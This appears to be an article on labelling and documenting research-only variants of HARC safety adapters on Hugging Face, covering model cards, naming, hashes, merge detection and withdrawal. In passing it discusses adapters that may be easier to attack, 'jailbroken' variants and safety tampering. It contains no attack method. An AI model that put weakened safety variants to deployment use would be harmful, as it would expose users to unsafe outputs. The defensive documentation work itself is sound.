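The card for autoRiver's ten HARC adapters has much less information. It lists each adapter's base model, drift penalty and margin and provides sample code, but Hugging Face displays a notice that the metadata is empty or missing. The card has no scores, no licence for the adapters and no link to the recommended version. The sample code loads the Qwen adapter with a margin of 0.3, so people who copy it unchanged will get an adapter without knowing how safe it is.

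The card describes the files as coming from "the HARC ablation experiment", which readers could mistake for the ablation in the HARC paper. For the paper's ablation, Chua and colleagues removed whole parts of the training recipe. autoRiver's adapters use the whole recipe with two settings changed, so the paper's ablation scores don't apply to them.

It is also unclear who made the adapters. The repository is on a personal account, autoRiver. Its adapters have the same rank and alpha (settings for an adapter's size and strength) as the recommended ones, and autoRiver names a training run called harc-ablate-qwen-llama-0727. But the HARC settings and code are public, so an outsider could have trained the adapters. Chua and colleagues' official card lists three repositories, none of them autoRiver's, and a different account, vincchua, uploaded their official files.

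A reader could settle the question by writing to the address in the paper or finding a link from Microsoft's pages to autoRiver's. A link from autoRiver's pages to Microsoft's would prove little, because anyone can add one. Until somebody confirms a connection, people who use the adapters should credit autoRiver, not Chua's team. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a proposal to add attribution and versioning to documentation standards, and both would have helped here.

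### A labelling procedure

A team can label a variant in the following order.

1. Put the status in the name, in words that will stay true. "Ablation", "baseline" and "research-only" describe why the variant exists. "Dominated" could become false after the next test, and existing copies would keep the old name.
2. Keep the variant apart from the recommended version. A variant with its own distinct fault should have its own repository, while a set of similar ones can share a repository with a subfolder for each. Hugging Face suggests separate repositories for quantized copies, with a link to the original and a note on differences in performance. If the subfolder's name includes "research-only", users have to put those words in their loading code, where colleagues will see them later.
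3. Open the card with a one-sentence warning and a link to the recommended version. Layerfault's *lora-anomaly-suite*, an adapter made for testing security scanners, has a good example at the top of its card: "do not use as a production model", in capitals.
4. Compare the variant with the recommended version and the untreated model in a table. Include confidence intervals, the number of prompts and the number of training runs, and write "unknown" where there is no score. The table should be text, because a program may not be able to read a picture.
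5. Describe the known failure and give a short test that reproduces it. For Jha's adapter, a user could run ten of the 122 items that the base model labelled controversial and see whether the label ever appears.
6. State the intended use, such as repeating a particular comparison, and the uses the variant is unfit for.
7. Choose a licence that the base model and training data allow. A research-only licence can also act as a second warning, because a company may check licences automatically even if nobody there reads the card. For a custom licence, publishers enter "other" and add a name and link, according to ConductAtlas' *hugging face model card guidelines*.
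8. Add machine-readable tags for the base model, the type of change and the status. Tags that advertise a fault, such as "jailbroken", would help misusers find the variant, so "not-for-deployment" is safer.
9. Give the base model's full name and the exact revision. For the HARC adapters, the name has to include "Instruct".
10. Publish a hash of every weights file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file gives a different code. Anyone with a copy can calculate its hash and check whether it is the file the team tested.

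Hugging Face could also display a message on the pages of models that nobody should deploy, similar to the one it already shows on pages tagged "not for all audiences". This message would be more visible than most model cards.

### What survives copying and merging

The most readable labels are also the easiest to lose when somebody uploads a copy.

| Label | Exact copy | Converted or quantized copy | Merged model |
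|---|---|---|---|
| Status in the name | If the uploader keeps it | If the uploader keeps it | If the new name includes it |
| Warning, scores and licence in the card | If the uploader copies the card | If the uploader copies the card | If the new card repeats them |
| Machine-readable tags | If the uploader copies the card | If the uploader enters them again | If the uploader lists every source model |
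| Base model named in an adapter's settings file | If the uploader includes that file | Depends on the software | No |
| Note inside the weights file | Yes | Depends on the software | Usually not |
| File hash | Yes | No | No |
| Test that reproduces the failure | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |

Adding a note to the weights file takes little effort. The common safetensors format can hold short text, so a team can use it to store a warning and the name of the recommended version. Few users will look inside the file, but someone investigating a renamed copy might.

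Merging an adapter into its base model hides the adapter without destroying all trace of it. For each large table of weights W that it changes, the adapter holds two much smaller tables, A and B. Merging multiplies these together, scales the result and adds it to the original:

merged weights = W + (α / r) × B × A

In autoRiver's adapters, α is 64 and r is 32, so the product of the adapter's two matrices is doubled. The merged model has the same structure as the base model, and users load it the same way. The sample code for Microsoft's *HARC Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, a merged model made with the recommended method, doesn't mention an adapter. A model merged with one of autoRiver's adapters would look the same to users.

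But someone who has the exact base model can subtract its weights, W, from the merged weights and compare the difference with 2 × B × A for each public adapter. If one of those adapters was used in the merge, its product will match the difference apart from rounding errors. Investigators need to know which base model to subtract, which is another reason to record the revision. Further training, heavy quantization or averaging with a third model can make the match less exact.

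### A sample card for one HARC ablation adapter

This card is for the adapter in autoRiver's sample code, which has the recommended drift penalty of 10 but a margin of 0.3 instead of 0.5. For each harmful prompt, the penalty for signals below the margin is:

max(0, margin − harm signal) + max(0, margin − refusal signal)

If both signals are at 0.4, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.2 and a margin of 0.3 gives none. The adapter may therefore be easier to attack than the recommended one, but without test results this is a guess, and the card should present it as one.

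The metadata would be:

```
base_model: Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
base_model_relation: adapter
license: unknown
tags:
- research-only
- not-for-deployment
- untested
```

The visible part would be:

The adapter `qwen2.5-7b-harc-ablation-kl10-m03-research-only` is intended for research on how the margin affects HARC. It should not be deployed, and is unfit for chatbots and safety filters, because its safety is unknown. The recommended HARC adapter is in `microsoft/HARC`, in the folder `adapters/harc_qwen2.5_7b`. This adapter has a margin of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the recommended one. The lower margin may make it easier to attack, but this is a guess. As of 5 December 2026 it was untested, so its failures, average attack score, refusal rate and average ability score are unknown. The comparison scores come from the HARC paper and are based on one training run and 250 XSTest prompts. The recommended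 adapter has an average attack score of 0.133, where lower is better, and an average ability score of 0.717, compared with 0.632 and 0.714 for untreated Qwen; the intervals for these four scores are unknown. The recommended adapter refused 2.6% of harmless XSTest prompts (about 1% to 6%), and untreated Qwen refused 9.1% (about 6% to 13%). autoRiver made this adapter, and its connection with the HARC team is unconfirmed. The base model has an Apache 2.0 licence, but its revision is unknown, as are the adapter's licence, training data, random seed and number of runs. The hash of the weights file has not yet been calculated.

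autoRiver could replace several of the unknowns in a few minutes, since whoever trained the adapter presumably knows the seed and the data. The scores would take longer, but anyone could produce them by running the paper's tests.

### Corrections, changes of status and withdrawal

According to research cited in *When Models Meet Users*, maintenance on Hugging Face consists largely of changes to metadata and output data, and publishers increasingly edit the documentation instead of the weights later in a model's life. Editing the documentation is also the right approach for a research variant, because if a team replaces the weights under the same name, the published scores no longer describe the file people download. A corrected file should have a new name and hash, and the old scores should stay with the old file.

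Even a carefully written card needs corrections. The HARC paper has three authors, but the citation on Microsoft's card leaves out Hao Wu. A mistake like that needs only a quick edit, but if a score was wrong, the team should add a dated note with the old value, the new value and the reason for the change, because other researchers may have used the old value.

The team should also notify people who published copies of the variant. It can find them by searching Hugging Face for models derived from the variant, but the search will miss copies whose owners didn't fill in the base-model field.

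New tests may show that a variant is better than the recommended method. Suppose somebody tests the ten HARC adapters and finds that one with a margin of 0.7 resists attacks better than the recommended one and refuses no more harmless requests. Both adapters' cards should then link to the result and describe the ranking as under review, since people who use the recommended adapter have no reason to visit the variant's card. Chua's team should change its recommendation only after a paired test on fresh prompts confirms the finding.

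A team should need less evidence to add a warning than to remove one, because a missing warning can lead to months of bad answers, while an unnecessary one wastes only a minute or two of a researcher's time. The Deep Ignorance card, for instance, should have a dated note about the later findings by Rosati's team next to its claim that filtering protects against tampering.

Hugging Face also has a metadata field that directs users to a newer version of a model. The field suits a variant that its makers have replaced, but it would be misleading for an ablation adapter because the recommended version may be older.

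A team should consider withdrawing a variant if the weights contain private data or break a licence, or if new evidence shows a risk of misuse that the team wouldn't have accepted at the start. A low score isn't a sufficient reason. If the team withdraws the variant, it should delete the weights but keep the page, with the name, hash, date, reason and a link to a substitute, so that people who already have the file can find out what is wrong with it. Keeping the page also keeps the name occupied. If the team deletes its whole account, someone else may be able to register the name and upload a different model, which old loading code would fetch.

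After an open release, the team can't recall existing copies and usually can't warn the people who have them. Jha's adapter had 11 downloads in a month, but the count doesn't show who downloaded it. A gated release at least gives the team contact details. Withdrawing a variant therefore works best for preventing future mistakes by honest users and does little to stop misusers who saved a copy.

Withdrawing a variant's weights prevents other researchers from repeating tests on them. The team should leave the scores and the outcome of each test item online, unless these are the reason for the withdrawal. If the law and the licence allow it, the team should also keep a private copy of the weights for named evaluators, so they can still check the published results.
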